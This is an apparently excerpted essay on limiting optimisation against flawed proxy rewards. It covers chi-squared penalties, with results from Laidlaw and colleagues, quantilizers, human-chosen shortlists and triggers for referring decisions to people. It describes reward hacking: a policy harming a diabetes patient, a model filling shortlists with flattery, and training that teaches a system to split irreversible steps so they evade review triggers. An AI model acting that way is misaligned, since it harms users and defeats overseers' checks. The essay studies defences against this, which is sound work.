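A system can also do great harm through actions that each look ordinary. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a machine that controls a simulated diabetes patient's insulin. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the machine gives slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy would, a penalty on differences in actions stays small, even though the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw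 and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the machine's policy and the base policy visit each combination of state and action.

They call a proxy correlated if r, its correlation with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits, is above zero. They prove that:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is found by dividing the new policy's visit frequencies by the base policy's, averaging that ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1. The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything the base policy never does. Suppose the proxy rises by 0.9 and χ² is 1. With a correlation of 0.8, true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.375. With a correlation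 of 0.4, the lower bound is about −0.04, so true reward might have fallen.

The chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalises things the base policy rarely does much more heavily than the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does. If the new policy visits a state a million times as often as the base policy, each visit adds about a million to the average used to compute χ², but only 13.8 to the one used for KL. The next table gives the true reward in five environments, where higher is better. The two penalty columns use the penalty strength that worked best in each case.

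| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without limit | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not given |
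| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every test, unlimited optimisation did far worse than the base policy, while the χ² penalty did better than it. The advantage of penalising states was largest in the diabetes and tomato tasks. The language model gave single answers, so the states it reached were its answers and the two approaches were the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the approaches to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

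In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that produced the highest true reward, but a designer who could measure true reward would have much less need for a proxy. Their formula for the strength, the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), also requires r, the proxy's correlation with the true reward. A designer could estimate r by having people rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and a rough estimate might be enough because the penalty worked fairly well over a range of strengths. But the machine must also learn to estimate how often each policy visits each state, and errors in that estimate weaken the guarantee.

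### Whether the stopping point can be known in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the point where optimisation turns harmful before reaching it, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. In the medical advice example, the best optimisation pressure is about 0.9, but it would be about 1.75 if dangerous answers made up one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. A designer who believed the rate was one in 10,000 when it was really one in 1,000 would choose 1.75 and get an average value of 0.27, compared with 0.49 from leaving the base policy alone. Random checks would help little, because she would need thousands of them to be fairly sure of seeing even one dangerous answer.

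A curve fitted to earlier results can help predict when true reward will fall. Gao and colleagues predicted this decline well beyond the range they had first measured, but they used a second model's scores as the true reward. If people provide the judgements instead, the designer has to pay for enough of them to fit the curve, and the curve might not predict a sudden change in behaviour like those Pan and colleagues observed.

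A designer can set a safe limit without knowing the best one. If the base policy's expected harm is at most 0.001 and people would tolerate 0.01, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 keeps expected harm within that tolerance, whatever is wrong with the proxy. The designer needs a reliable upper estimate of the base policy's harm. Decades of records may provide one for human traders or doctors, but nobody has comparable records for a new kind of AI system acting alone. The limit will also usually be stricter than necessary, because it allows for the worst possible proxy.

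Limiting training may also fail to limit the trained system. Early stopping ends the search for high-scoring behaviour, but the resulting system may do its own planning when people use it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* mentions the worry that such systems implicitly pursue an objective after training, and leaves it to future research to establish when they are safe.

### Letting a person choose from a shortlist

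A designer can also use the proxy to search widely but leave the final decision to a person. For example, suppose the true values of 100 options are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. A person who examines an option learns its true value.

If she examines all 100 options, she gets the best of 100 draws, which averages 2.51. If she trusts the proxy instead, she gets the option with the highest score. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest averages √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55. True value and error vary equally, so on average half of any score is true value, and the option is worth about 1.77.

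Now suppose she examines only the ten options with the highest scores. The expected value of her choice can be approximated in three steps:

1. The top ten of 100 standard normal draws average about 1.73. Their scores therefore average 1.41 × 1.73 = 2.44, and their true values average half of that, or 1.22.
2. Among these ten options, true values have a standard deviation of about 0.75. Most of this comes from the errors, which leave the true value of an option with a known score uncertain by 0.71.
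3. The best of ten normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1.22 + 1.54 × 0.75 = 2.38.

This is approximate because the true values of the top ten don't quite follow a normal distribution.

| Method | Options examined | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Examine ten options at random | 10 | 1.5 |
| Trust the proxy | 0 | 1.8 |
| Examine the proxy's top ten | 10 | roughly 2.4 |
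| Examine every option | 100 | 2.5 |

A person who examines ten options shortlisted by the proxy achieves most of what they would by examining 100. This works better than using the proxy alone or having a person choose from ten random options, because the proxy removes most of the poor options and the person catches its mistakes among the rest.

The best option makes the shortlist only about three times in four. This matters little here, because the shortlist usually includes another good option when the best is missing. It matters more when the proxy systematically underrates the best kind of option. Suppose a hospital shortlists surgeons by the survival rate of their patients, and its best surgeons take the most dangerous cases. Those surgeons will never reach the shortlist, and a committee that sees only the shortlist can't discover the mistake. Adding one or two random candidates to each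 shortlist would rarely put the best surgeon on it, but over many appointments it would show the committee whether the proxy underrates the candidates it normally excludes.

A shortlist also gets worse if the machine can construct its own options. The top ten of 100 existing applicants include some good ones, but the top ten of a billion generated documents could all exploit the same flaw in the proxy. The person choosing therefore needs the right to reject the whole list. If she recognises the exploits, rejecting them prevents the harm but leaves her with nothing, so the designer should also require the ten options to differ substantially from one another.

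The calculation depends most on the judge making different mistakes from the proxy. If her rating contained the same error as the proxy score, she would pick the option at the top of the list and get 1.77, or about 2.2 if it contained half of that error. Shared errors are likely when a reward model has learned from the judge's choices or from those of similar people. If she prefers answers that flatter her, the reward model fills the shortlist with flattery, and she picks the most flattering answer on it. Showing her the proxy scores could have a similar effect, so it is better to hide them and put the options in random order.

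A judge's errors also matter when they are independent of the proxy's. If they are as large as the proxy's, she would get only about 1.9 from the top ten by relying entirely on her own rating, and about 2.0 by averaging it with the proxy score. She should therefore see the scores, but only after she has recorded her own opinion.

### When to refer a decision to a person

When a system makes a million decisions a month, people don't have time to choose from a shortlist for each one, so the system needs a rule for which decisions to refer to them. Its confidence about which option is better is a poor guide on its own. Suppose the system assigns a 95 per cent probability to a new drug being better for a patient than her present one, by 2 units of value, and a specialist could find out for certain.

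| If the new drug is worse, by how much | Average gain from switching now | Average gain after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The machine is equally confident in both cases, and in both it would switch the drug if it couldn't ask anyone. But asking is worth ten times as much in the second case, because the specialist would prevent a much larger loss. The machine should refer a case whenever asking is worth more than the specialist's time. If half an hour of that time is worth 0.5 units, the machine should refer only the second case.

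This calculation relies on the machine's own probabilities, which may be wrong in just the cases where a person is most needed. Designers can therefore add triggers that don't depend on the machine's confidence:

- The base policy would rarely or never take the proposed action.
- Several reward models, trained on different people's judgements, disagree about it.
- Its effects would be hard to reverse.
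- It is part of a small random sample of all decisions, which people examine to find out what the other triggers miss.

The first trigger uses the same information as a quantilizer or a χ² penalty, but it refers the case to a person to decide instead of prohibiting the action. Until the person decides, the machine should follow the base policy, if that is safe. Designers should also keep the triggers out of the system's reward. If a referral lowered the reward, training would favour behaviour that avoided the triggers, including splitting one irreversible step into several that each looked minor.

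The number of referrals has to match the number of reviewers available. If 2 per cent of a million monthly decisions go to reviewers who spend a minute on each, the work takes 333 hours a month, or about two full-time reviewers. At 20 per cent, it takes more than 20. If a company hired only two people for that larger workload, they would probably approve almost everything.

### The capability given up

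All these limits exclude good surprises along with bad ones. A human researcher might propose a new treatment for cancer only once in 10¹⁵ attempts, and an exploit that merely appears to cure it just as rarely. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 would then propose each of them at most once in 10¹³ attempts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* says that the great promise of very capable AI is that it could do things people don't know how to do, which requires going well beyond a base policy that imitates them. The paper describes reducing the risk without giving up this capability as an important open problem.

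The results of Laidlaw and colleagues give some idea of how much improvement is lost by limiting optimisation. For traffic, training with the χ² penalty on states and actions achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward would have achieved. The figure was about 86 per cent for diabetes but only 11 per cent for the pandemic. A designer without the true reward could not have told which of these cases she was in.

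Having the machine produce a shortlist for people to choose from gives up less than limiting how hard it optimises, because the machine can still search far beyond what people would have thought of. However, this works only if people can tell which options are good. If a machine proposes ten reactor designs and no engineer can tell within a month which are safe, the engineers can spend longer on each, ask for simpler designs or build none.
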